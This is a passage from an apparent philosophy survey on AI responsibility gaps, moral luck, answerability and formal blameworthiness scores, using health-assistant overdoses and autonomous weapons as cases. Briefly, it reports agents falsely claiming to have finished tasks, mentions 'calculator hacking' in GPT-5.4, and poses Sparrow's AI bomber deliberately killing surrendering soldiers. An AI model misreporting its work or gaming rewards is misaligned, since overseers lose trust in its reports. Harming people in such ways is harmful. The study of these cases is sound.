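Step 1 relies on the control principle, but a lot depends on what people are supposed to control. Nagel's driver with the neglected brakes didn't control where the child would run, and nobody thinks this excuses him for neglecting the brakes. Similarly, a manufacturer may be unable to predict what a lift will do and still have full control over whether to sell it, how thoroughly to test it and what to tell the buyers. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it may be the main one for deciding whether anyone is to blame.

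Another of Matthias's examples raises doubt about whether the problem is new. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He then imagines a vehicle that learns to judge terrain from video images and also falls down a hole. It isn't obvious why the first loss is an ordinary accident and the second a threat to society's moral framework. His answer seems to be that such cases will become more common as people rely on these machines more.

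### The bomber that kills surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. In his example, an aircraft directed by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft understood the situation and bombed them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources or because the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers putting the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft or the aircraft itself on trial, and argues that none of these options is satisfactory.

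He relies less on prediction than Matthias does and more on autonomy. He argues that if an action comes from an agent's own ends and reasoning, nobody else is responsible for it. So the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less we can hold its programmers and commanders responsible. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), describe the result as a machine competent enough to clear the humans of responsibility but not competent enough to be responsible itself. The argument implicitly relies on the control principle, since the officer is cleared because the aircraft made the decision. But another agent's decision doesn't always clear the person who made it possible. An officer who sends out a soldier known for killing prisoners shares the blame if the soldier does it again.

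Sparrow also explains why it would matter if nobody were responsible. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute a war crime without a defendant. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons for which it would *typically* be impossible to find anyone responsible, and concludes that using them would be unethical. Requiring a human to approve each strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the pace of battle to push armies to drop the requirement.

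Psychologists have since tested how the public responds to versions of this case. Whatever their results, the relatives and the prosecutor want different things. A family can get an honest account of why someone died even if nobody did wrong, but a war crimes prosecutor needs someone who did wrong.

### When people want a culprit

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued that when something terrible happens, people want to see somebody punished and expect the law to do it. If machines cause more of the harm, and neither the machines nor the people behind them deserve punishment, that desire has no proper target. He called this a retribution gap. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, summarises Danaher's worry as a loss of public trust in the rule of law.

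A retribution gap arises when people want someone punished for a harm but nobody is guilty of it. A court that convicted an engineer just to satisfy that demand would commit an injustice.

Gogoshin thinks people should resist the desire for retribution, and cites a reply to Danaher by Peter Königs. Königs points out that legal penalties can serve future goals, such as preventing the next accident, and he thinks such penalties can satisfy the public's desire for justice. They might, depending on what the public is angry about. Someone who wants the developer to suffer may not be satisfied by a fine whose stated purpose is to improve testing.

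### Four developers

Suppose that, besides the two firms that skipped the dosing test, two others took proper care. They ran the test, fixed the problems it found, told users to check doses with a pharmacist and kept watching for errors after release. One never had a problem. The other's assistant gave a dose ten times too high in reply to an odd combination of words that no reasonable test would have included, and the user ended up in hospital.

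| Developer | If results can add to blame | If results never affect blame |
|---|---|---|
| Careless, and a user is hurt | To blame for the carelessness, and more so because of the injury | To blame for the carelessness |
| Careless, and nobody is hurt | To blame for the carelessness | Exactly as much to blame as the careless firm that hurt someone |
| Careful, and a user is hurt | Not to blame | Not to blame |
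| Careful, and nobody is hurt | Not to blame | Not to blame |

The dispute over result luck affects only whether one of the two careless firms deserves more blame than the other. People who think results are irrelevant can still blame both firms heavily, because they can regard skipping a drug-safety test as very bad even when nobody asks about heart drugs.

Nobody has to take a side on moral luck to decide whether the careful firm is to blame for its user's injury. Even Moore and Hartman argue from cases in which somebody was already at fault, and this firm wasn't.

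So if there is a responsibility gap, it consists of harms that happened despite proper care, which makes it much narrower than Matthias concluded. A firm with poor testing can't excuse itself by saying that its model is unpredictable, because it was at fault for releasing such a model without learning what it could about the model's behavior.

On Zimmerman's view, the careless firm is to blame both for skipping the test and for the injury, even though it had no control over the exact answer the assistant gave. Being to blame for the injury too makes it no worse than the lucky firm. A stricter philosopher could say that the firm is to blame only for skipping the test, because people are to blame only for their choices and never for what follows from them. But then nobody is to blame for any injury, including those caused by arrows and lorries, so the gap is not specific to AI.

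How many harms happen despite proper care depends on what proper care means for a system that everyone knows will make mistakes. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it sometimes diagnoses cancer in healthy people. He thinks the programmer has done the best anyone could and that society accepts the risk because the benefits are larger. If he is right about the benefits, nobody is at fault for the false alarms, but if he is wrong, somebody was at fault for putting the program into use. Either way, blame depends on the decision to use the program, not on whether anybody could have predicted a particular diagnosis.

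### Ordinary negligence and ordinary accidents

Oimann and Tollon sort the replies to the gap argument into three groups. Some philosophers say that people do meet the usual conditions for responsibility, some say that nobody is responsible because the harm was an accident, and some want to change the conditions. Oimann and Tollon think that much of the disagreement is older than AI. One side thinks that responsibility depends on capacities such as control and knowledge, whatever other people think. The other follows Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that our practices of holding each other responsible, through attitudes such as resentment, determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon found gap theorists only on the capacities side.

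Whether responsibility depends on our practices or on capacities affects what evidence could settle the question. If it depends on our practices, a survey in which most people blame the manufacturer is at least relevant, although defenders of this view usually add that the blame must be fitting. Without that condition, a majority could make small children responsible by resenting them. If responsibility depends on capacities, the survey shows only what people believe.

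Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that our everyday concepts of responsibility can cope with the new machines. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue similarly, and in detail, in *Artificial agents*. They think people who see a responsibility gap usually make one of two mistakes. They may assume that a terrible result calls for blame without checking whether everyone involved had a justification or an excuse, or they may overlook someone who is indirectly to blame. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but could have prevented the crash while still sober.

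With machines, the person indirectly to blame is often someone else who acted far away and much earlier. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks imagine a factory where safety officers fail to install crucial safeguards and a machine then injures a worker. The people running the machine that day have an excuse, but the safety officers don't. Negligent engineers can be to blame in the same way when a self-driving car with no operator injures someone. This also answers the fear that technology companies will use AI to escape blame, because a company that sets up a machine to do something wrong for that purpose is to blame for setting it up.

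This covers the careless developers. For the careful ones, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that what happened was an accident and that blame is not fitting. They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. As they define it, a gap exists when blame is fitting for what a machine did but no human can be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So it must be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the definition.

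The argument works against that definition, but a simpler definition avoids it. If a responsibility gap is just a harm for which nobody deserves blame, the idea isn't contradictory, and we can ask whether such gaps are bad. Sparrow thinks they are, partly because a human pilot would stand trial for the same harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than a pilot. When a toddler hurts somebody, we don't think that any blame is missing. We would, however, blame anyone who put a toddler in charge of a bomber.

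### Many contributors

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible. The other arises if we stop looking for responsible individuals and accept that a group, such as a company, can itself be responsible.

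Many harms that seem to be nobody's fault are probably the fault of a firm. Suppose that a firm's data team recorded doses in micrograms, its interface team displayed them as milligrams, and each had good reason to think the other had dealt with units. No employee did anything very bad, but the firm was careless, because a competent firm would have made it somebody's job to check.

However, we can't infer that a firm is to blame just because none of its staff are. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks criticise the philosopher David Copp for a similar inference. Copp held that if everyone in an organisation has an excuse and it is still implausible that nobody is to blame, the organisation itself must be a moral agent that we can blame. They object that a group that can't respond to moral considerations is exempt from blame, however strongly people feel that somebody should be blamed. In the example of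 the mixed-up units, the case against the firm is that it had no procedure for checking, which would have been a fault even if nobody had taken the drug.

The reduction also doesn't cover every case. A single programmer can write a small tool, test it properly, release it and still hurt someone. The harm then seems to be just an accident, since there is nobody to share the blame with and no organisation to take it over.

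### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think we should worry less about missing blame and more about missing control. They say an agent has a "control gap" if its control falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. A self-driving car that can't recognise pedestrians at dusk, for example, has a control gap even if nobody has yet crossed in front of it. The people who design, make and regulate such machines have a duty to close these gaps. If they fail, they are directly to blame for the failure and indirectly to blame for any accident that follows.

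In the four cases, this separates careless developers from careful ones, regardless of who got hurt. It also gives developers something to do. They can try to make the machine respond to moral reasons, or give human operators enough understanding and influence to correct it. If neither is possible, they can add safety barriers or restrict where the machine operates, as with rules that keep drones away from built-up areas.

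But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far when they say that a machine's control gap will always be due to a failure by the people behind it. Some flaws may be so well hidden that no reasonable test would find them. A system with such a flaw could be much too dangerous to use even though nobody had been careless. The same example counts against their claim that a blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risk. Once somebody discovers the flaw, leaving the system in use becomes a fault.

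### Whether a harm without a culprit is bad

Demirtas, who used the case of many assassins to argue against result luck, takes up this question in another 2025 paper, *AI Responsibility Gap: Not New, Inevitable, Unproblematic*. He thinks nobody is responsible for some AI harms, but that older technologies raise the same concern and that it is no reason to avoid AI. This fits his rejection of result luck, because if an injury never adds to the blame anyone deserves, an injury nobody is responsible for leaves no blame unassigned.

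Gogoshin also thinks that AI neither creates this problem nor makes it worse, but for a more radical reason. On this view, the whole practice of blaming is flawed, and the things we should care about, such as encouraging responsible behaviour and reducing harm, don't depend on it. Someone who agrees that the problem is old can still worry about how often it will come up. Societies cope with a few accidents that are nobody's fault, but they might not cope as well if most serious harms were like that. Sparrow objected to a type of weapon for which such cases would be typical, so pointing to the occasional blameless accident doesn't answer the objection.

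In a 2022 paper, Danaher went further and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. The doctor can pretend the choice isn't tragic, make it and live with the burden, or pass both the choice and the burden to a colleague. Danaher suggests that letting machines make such choices could spare everyone some of this burden, but only if we accept that nobody is to blame for what the machine chooses.

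This is a reasonable case for some gaps, though it covers fairly few of the harms that people worry about. Giving a patient ten times too much of a heart drug, for example, isn't a tragic choice. Even when a machine decides who gets a hospital bed, somebody has to choose the machine and its criteria, and that person is at fault if the criteria are unfair. The family of the patient who didn't get the bed will also want to know why, and telling them that a machine decided, so there is nobody to ask, would be a poor answer.

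### Goetze on taking responsibility without being to blame

Blame is one of several things that may be missing after an accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap and call the one Matthias described a culpability gap. Some philosophers accept that nobody may be culpable and ask what the people behind the system owe anyway.

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) compares AI developers to parents. A child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did nothing wrong, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is all right and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being parents. Dog owners are in a similar position when their dog bites someone.

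Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement. People are entangled with someone or something if it is unclear where their own agency ends and the other's behaviour begins. Parents, for example, have shaped their child's character, but the child also acts independently. Goetze describes even Williams's lorry driver as entangled with his own past self, because it is uncertain what he might have done differently.

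Developers are entangled with their systems in two ways. They choose the training data, design the rewards, adjust the settings and decide when training is finished, so their intentions influence what the system does even though they didn't write its rules. Their professional role also puts them in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. After an accident they should therefore apologise, explain what happened, help compensate the victims if possible and change the system. Goetze suggests that after an unjust killing by an autonomous weapon, its developers might even give up their military contracts.

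This explains quite well why the engineer owes more than a bystander, but it is less convincing about how much each person owes. For Goetze, entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to someone's identity, which is why parents usually owe more for their children than citizens do for their country. By that standard, an engineer who lives for her work owes the injured patient more than a colleague who thinks of it as just a job, even if they wrote the same code. This seems unfair to the engineer who cares. The account also relies on the boundary between people's contributions being unclear, but the team would still seem to owe the patient an apology if investigators worked out exactly whose choices led to which parts of the accident.

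Goetze says that people who take responsibility should take on some of the duties of someone who was at fault, and feel bad about what happened. Engineers may find this hard to tell from being blamed. But on this account, nobody is entitled to resent or punish them simply because the accident happened. If they refuse to do anything for the victim, that can be a further wrong, but they control whether they refuse. Still, parents who feel something like remorse after their adult child commits a violent crime could easily conclude that they must have done something to deserve the feeling.

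### Kiener on owing an answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), asks for less than Goetze and states more exactly who owes it. He holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He calls this strict answerability because they needn't have been at fault. Williams's lorry driver meets both conditions, since he hit the child and every driver has an obligation to guard against collisions. The driver owes the parents an explanation and an assurance that he was taking care. This can be as brief as saying that he did his best and that it went wrong for reasons beyond his control. The parents are entitled to hear it from him even if they already know it.

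Strict answerability differs from strict liability, under which it makes no difference whether someone was careful. In Kiener's scheme, the person's answer should contain evidence of care, which protects them from blame.

To explain why the driver owes anything, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today and don't, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener applies this to the obligation to guard against harm. Once it is too late to prevent the accident, the next best thing includes answering to the people it hurt. A driver who dismissed the accident as bad luck would disrespect them and so harm them further.

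One difficulty with the comparison is that the parent didn't go to the beach, while the careful driver did everything his obligation required. Kiener replies that what happened still didn't match what the driver's precautions were for. He doesn't claim that his argument is conclusive, only that it best explains what we expect from people after such accidents. I might doubt that an obligation someone has fully met can still leave something owed, but it is hard to deny that a driver who shrugs off the accident has behaved badly.

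Kiener therefore thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. In Kiener's example, a self-driving car's software, written by Carol, sometimes mistakes a brief break in fog for clear conditions and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and so must any testers, interface designers, regulators and executives who contributed and had a duty to guard against crashes. A person's share in the crash may affect how strong their duty to answer for it is, but a small share doesn't remove that duty.

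He admits that having too many people to question is also a problem. Nobody can question everyone who contributed to a modern AI system, and picking out a few of them would be arbitrary. One solution is for a suitable person or firm to volunteer to answer, which gives others permission to question them. In the overdose case, the natural volunteer would be the firm that released the assistant. This is sensible, but firms have less reason to volunteer the more they have to hide.

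Another objection is that the gap is still there, because owing an answer isn't the same as deserving blame. Kiener replies that there is a gap only if something we *need* is missing. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and we don't call that a gap. If everyone who contributed to an accident gives a proper answer, he doesn't see what blame would add, unless the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. I think that is right for the overdose by the careful firm, but it is harder to accept for Sparrow's soldiers. Their families would get the explanation Kiener says they deserve, but if the answers reveal no fault, there will be nobody to prosecute, and Sparrow's worry about deterring war crimes remains.

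Strict answerability seems different from blame, because people can discharge it by truthfully explaining that they took proper care. But who owes that explanation still depends on luck. In another of Kiener's examples, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up and crash. Without that glitch, a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same. Kiener says that only Dan must answer, because Carol's system never came into play. But anyone trying to prevent the next crash would have as much reason to question Carol as Dan.

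### Luck in what the instructions cover

Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, apply strict answerability to AI agents that work without constant supervision. They cite Williams and Nagel and accept that their approach moves moral luck without removing it. For example, a research group leader can't check every message her AI secretary sends, so she writes instructions beforehand, reads the records afterwards and revises the instructions. Her luck then depends on whether her instructions happened to anticipate the situations that came up, and no longer on whether the secretary handles one message well.

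This could turn bad luck into fault, because people may conclude after an unexpected leak that the instructions must have been inadequate. Baum and colleagues try to prevent this by separating the duty to answer for what happened from the judgment of that answer. The leader is answerable whatever the outcome, but she is open to blame only if her instructions were sloppy or she never read the records. If the software failed to follow good instructions, the company that provided it must also answer, but this doesn't reduce what the leader has to answer for.

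If two leaders write equally sloppy instructions, luck may decide which of them has to explain herself to an angry colleague, but it doesn't make her instructions worse than the other's. The same conclusion applies to the two firms that skipped the dosing test. Whoever hears the leader's explanation has to judge her instructions by what she could have known when she wrote them, which may be difficult after the leak.

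Baum and colleagues also hold that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if nobody can properly oversee it. They think the record of deployed agents suggests that current systems don't meet their requirements. In one red-teaming study they cite, researchers looked for failures in live agents and found agents reporting that they had finished tasks when they hadn't. If Baum and colleagues are right, someone who puts such an agent in charge of high-risk work today may be at fault for deploying it, however carefully they wrote the instructions.

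## Calculating blame from risk instead of results

To judge a decision by what people could have known when they made it, we need some idea of how much risk they took. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes a "degree of blameworthiness" from 0 to 1. It measures how much an act raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with something else the person could have done. The score is lower if the alternative would have required a sacrifice.

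### A score for the untested release

Call the act *a*, an alternative *a′* and the bad outcome φ. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with the difference in probability, which they set to zero if the alternative would have been riskier:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

They then shrink this difference if the alternative costs more, where c is the expected cost of an option:

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

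An act's overall score is the highest score it gets when compared with any one alternative. The person judging chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any option. The larger N is, the less a high cost excuses. The score has to account for cost because of cases like Bob's, where he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. By doing nothing, Bob made Tom's death certain when he could have prevented it, but we don't normally blame him.

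Take one of the firms with an untested health assistant. Suppose releasing it untested carried a 3% chance of seriously hurting a user, and testing it first would have lowered that to 1% at an extra cost of 10 units. If N is 100, the score is 0.02 × 90/100, or 0.018. The firm could also have abandoned the product, which would have removed the risk at an extra cost of, say, 60 units.

| Alternative to releasing now | Chance of harm | Extra cost | Score if N = 100 | Score if N = 1,000 |
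|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | 1% | 10 | 0.018 | 0.0198 |
| Abandon the product | 0% | 60 | 0.012 | 0.0282 |

The firm's score comes from skipping the test when N is 100, and from releasing the assistant at all when N is 1,000. The choice of N therefore also affects what the firm should have done instead, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that this choice is somewhat subjective.

The formula leaves out everything that happens after the release. Consistent with the control principle, both firms with untested assistants score 0.018, even though one firm's user ended up in hospital. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call blameworthiness in this sense "purely prospective".

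The score also leaves out how bad the harm would be. Raising someone's chance of a headache by two percentage points gets the same score as raising their chance of death by two points. To distinguish the two, we would have to multiply the score by the seriousness of the harm. The result would resemble Nagel's rough product of fault and seriousness, but with possible harm in place of actual harm.

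A firm that tests first also scores above zero. Compared with abandoning the product, it gets 0.01 × 50/100, or 0.005. This seems to conflict with the idea that a careful firm isn't to blame, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that other people might use the word "responsible" for what they measure. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five is responsible for that death, but many people wouldn't blame them. To decide whether the firm is to blame, we still have to decide whether the risk was worth taking.

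### Where the 3% comes from

The formula can use the probability the firm should have assigned instead of its own estimate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read a warning about patients with heart conditions. They would use the probability he would have assigned had he read the warning. Likewise, a founder can't get a lower score just by being sure everything will be fine.

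This is harder to apply to a test that nobody ran, because the doctor's warning already existed and the test results don't. Suppose that two firms skipped the test, and only one firm's assistant has a dosing error that it would have exposed. If we use the probability each firm would have estimated after testing, the firm with the error gets a much higher score, even though both firms had the same information. Using the probability each firm would have estimated without the test keeps luck out. It also seems fairer, because both firms were at fault for not finding out.

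Another problem is that the same act can belong to many groups of events, each with its own rate of harm. *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree* (Placani and Broadhead, 2021) uses this "reference class problem" to question whether blame can track risk. In its example, John threatens Mary with a knife. Mary is 34, has haemophilia and is trained in jujitsu. The risk to her looks very high if we group her with haemophiliacs, lower with women of her age, and lower still with jujitsu masters. But John can't be blameworthy to three different degrees for the same threat. Some philosophers recommend using the narrowest group with reliable statistics, but several groups may be equally narrow, and the narrowest of all contains only Mary, which is too few people to give a reliable rate.

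For the firm, we could use the rate of harm among all chatbots, among health assistants, or among health assistants that use the same model and were never tested on dosing. The last group fits best, but it may include only two assistants.

Placani and Broadhead suggest basing John's blame on the risk he thought he was imposing, and checking this against what a reasonable person would have believed on the same evidence. If nobody could have known about Mary's haemophilia, it doesn't affect his blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take a similar approach. It doesn't entirely solve the problem, because reasonable people base many of their estimates on statistics about groups. AI developers can at least produce some statistics of their own by running a system many times before release. But such forecasts can be badly wrong, as OpenAI's was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

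The reference class problem seems more serious for the exact score than for the verdict. The 3% and the 1% might both be wrong, but on any sensible estimate a drug-safety test lowers the risk, and skipping it to save a little time was careless.

### When harm is the aim

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. An act is intended if the person had at least two options and expected none of the others to turn out better. The person intended to affect certain outcomes if another option would have been at least as good for them had those outcomes been guaranteed to turn out as they would under the act. If several sets of outcomes pass this test, the smallest is the intended one. The intended result is the one the person would have liked best among those they thought possible. So a surgeon whose patient dies during a risky lung operation intended a cure.

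For example, Louis plants a bomb at a lunch table to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Sibella is having lunch with Rufus. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if it didn't affect Sibella. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

By this definition, a firm that skipped the dosing test only to save time intended to launch on schedule, because it would have run the test if testing wouldn't have delayed the launch. It didn't intend to hurt anyone. A firm that skipped the test in case it revealed a danger intended to avoid having evidence of one. Both firms could have the same risk score, so we need the definition of intention to tell them apart.

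Placani and Broadhead argue that when someone intends a harm, its probability may not affect how much blame they deserve. Devin wants to blind his husband, Angel, and buys a chemical to put in Angel's contact lens solution. In one version, the only chemical on sale has a 10% chance of blinding him, and in the other it has a 60% chance. If the harm is equally severe in both, Devin's risk score is six times higher in the second version. But he has the same aim in both, goes to the same trouble, and would have bought the stronger chemical if he could. Placani and Broadhead think he is plausibly just as blameworthy either way.

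They acknowledge that this argument relies on rejecting moral luck, since what is on sale is part of Devin's circumstances and a matter of luck. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also leave open how to combine their score with intention, so the objection applies mainly to using the score alone. It matters less when judging a company that releases a risky product and hopes for the best. Such a company isn't trying to hurt anyone, so the size of the risk it accepted is a good guide to how little it cared.

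Still, a score based on risk removes luck in results but not luck in circumstances. Two equally lax firms could get very different scores because one happened to win a contract for a health assistant and the other for a recipe finder.

### Beckers brings results back

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) makes responsibility for an outcome depend on what happened, because the agent's act must actually have caused the outcome. The agent must also have believed that another act would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely while making the agent less likely to cause it.

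In Beckers's example, two assassins shoot at the same victim. The faster bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the other bullet misses. The slower assassin isn't responsible for the death, although Beckers thinks it was still blameworthy to shoot. Similarly, the lucky firm isn't responsible for an injury, because nobody was injured.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is zero for an agent who isn't responsible. For anyone else, it is the increase in the probability of the outcome, plus a weighted amount for any increase in the probability of causing it. If we set that weight to zero and treat testing first as the only alternative to releasing now, a firm that hurt someone by skipping the test scores 0.02 and the lucky firm scores 0.

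The causal condition can also distinguish between two kinds of unlucky firm. Suppose that testing removes some faults, never adds any, and cuts the risk of hurting someone from 3% to 1%. Then of every three firms that hurt someone after an untested release, one on average would have hurt the same person even after testing. That firm was careless to skip the test, but skipping it didn't cause the injury. Investigators might have to run the missing test afterwards to find out which kind of firm they have.

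None of this means the unlucky firm deserves more blame. Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame and as a precondition for it. The two definitions fit Zimmerman's distinction quite well. Beckers's definition helps to settle what a firm is to blame for, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's helps to settle how much it is to blame.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula conflicts with Beckers's definition when harm would have happened anyway. In a firing squad of ten soldiers, each certain that the others will shoot, no soldier changes the probability that the prisoner dies, so the formula gives each a score of zero. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible, so the definition includes the probability of causing the outcome. Each soldier could have lowered that probability by refusing to shoot, without making the death any more likely.

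An AI company that releases a dangerous system because a competitor would have released one anyway is making the soldier's argument. The more certain it can reasonably be about the competitor, the lower its risk score. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice the same problem with fishermen who all overfish because they expect everyone else to. Each may get a very low score even though together they destroy the fishery. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest scoring the fishermen as a group, which gives a number close to 1, but they leave how to divide the group's blame among its members to further research. Until somebody solves this, the formula can produce its own responsibility gap by giving everyone who knowingly took part in a harm a score near zero.

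### One user's luck and a developer's total

So far the firm has made one decision with one chance of harm. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether we should look at a machine's risky choices from the point of view of a single user or that of a designer, who decides many of them at once.

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching someone stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing this person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes means fewer expected deaths, 0.002 compared with 0.003, but many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. Thoma thinks that choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

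Now suppose a designer has to decide 100,000 independent cases like this in advance. Staying in the lane would kill about 300 people. Changing lanes would kill about 200, with about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. A designer who chose to stay in the lane would be unreasonably cautious about each case and would almost certainly cause more deaths overall. Thoma thinks it would be unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only from the designer's point of view, or to hold designers responsible for the total number of deaths if they followed the users' preferences.

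Luck also matters less as the number of uses grows. Suppose an AI system causes one serious harm per million uses. A person who uses it 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of causing any harm. If a million people each use it that much, the developer should expect about 1,000 harms from the billion uses, with a standard deviation of about 32. A total below 850 or above 1,150 would be very unlikely. About a thousand of the users will cause harm, even though they did nothing different from the roughly 999,000 who never will.

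The developer's results are therefore good evidence of how careful it was. A competitor that tested more thoroughly and halved the rate would expect about 500 harms, give or take 22. If the two companies have similar users, luck can't plausibly explain the difference between 500 and 1,000. Judging by results and judging by process should usually lead to the same verdict for large developers when harms are independent, but not for users.

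At this scale, the score from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula depends heavily on how the bad outcome is defined. If it is "at least one user gets hurt", both developers are almost certain to cause it, so the careless one scores about zero because more testing would barely have lowered the probability. If it is "more than 750 users get hurt", the careless developer scores close to 1 before any discount for cost. It makes more sense to compare the expected number of harms, or the risk to each user, which the careless developer doubled.

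### One hidden flaw

These calculations assume that each use is independent, but every copy of a model can share the same flaw. Suppose the developer's whole risk comes from one hidden flaw, which has a 10% chance of existing and would cause 10,000 harms. The expected number of harms is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is now 3,000. About nine in ten developers that take this risk will harm nobody, and the rest will each cause 10,000 harms.

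A clean record is then only weak evidence of care. If better testing would have cut the chance of the flaw from 10% to 5%, 95% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones would hurt nobody. A disaster is stronger evidence, because it is twice as likely at a careless developer, though careful developers will have some too. So luck still affects a developer's record even after a billion uses, and anyone who wants to know how careful it was has to look at what it did before the release. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, the careless developer's blame score is 0.05 compared with testing more, before any discount for cost, whether or not the flaw exists.

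### Sharing the cost of a shared risk

If a million people take the same risk and a thousand of them are unlucky, it seems unfair to make the thousand pay for all the damage. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) proposes that all users of self-driving cars share the cost of accidents, assuming the cars drive more safely than the average person and have no driver who could usefully step in.

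Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that we could blame the people inside a self-driving car for failing to prevent a crash. According to German statistics for 2005 to 2009, cars had about one accident with injuries per 1.46 million kilometres. Someone in a safer self-driving car would have to keep watching for a danger that might come up once every two million kilometres. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think few people could concentrate for that long, and that blaming someone who never had a real chance to intervene is a form of defamation.

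But people who use these cars still know that they are putting others at risk. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that all users should share responsibility for crashes, rather than each being responsible only for their own car's crashes, because a user whose car crashes did nothing different from the rest. Everyone would pay through a tax or mandatory insurance, perhaps partly according to how far they drive. The payment isn't a penalty, because using the car wasn't wrong. For the AI system with a million users and a thousand harms, if each harm cost $100,000, every user would pay $100. If users instead paid only for harms from their own use, one in a thousand would owe $100,000.

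Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also use self-driving cars to argue against moral luck. Nagel thinks that results affect how much we blame drivers only if they were already at fault. But even careful drivers knowingly put others at risk, so perhaps no driver is entirely without fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin find it absurd that luck should not matter at all for a perfect driver but matter enormously for one who is even slightly at fault. This objection to Nagel isn't very strong, because he can say that blame grows with the fault, so a tiny fault leads to only a little extra blame. The proposal doesn't depend on the objection, because someone can believe in moral luck and still want to share the cost of accidents.

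A better objection is that users can't make the cars safer, while manufacturers can. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want to limit what manufacturers owe, so that fear of lawsuits doesn't hold back cars that would save lives, but they would keep some liability as an incentive to improve. Thoma points out that holding companies responsible would also avoid the problem of luck among users. If a company paid for every accident and raised its prices to cover the cost, its customers would share the cost anyway, and the company would still have a reason to prevent accidents.

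Sharing costs works best when harms are independent. A fund that could pay for 1,150 injuries would almost never run out if each use carried its own small risk. With the hidden flaw, the fund would pay nothing nine times out of ten, and the tenth time it would cover less than an eighth of the claims. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon describes a similar worry among insurers. He says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's AI agent, but not an upstream failure that causes a thousand losses at once. Spreading customers across several AI providers may not solve this. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports that researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that AI losses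 can spread even among clients with different providers.

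## Experiments on how people judge lucky and unlucky humans

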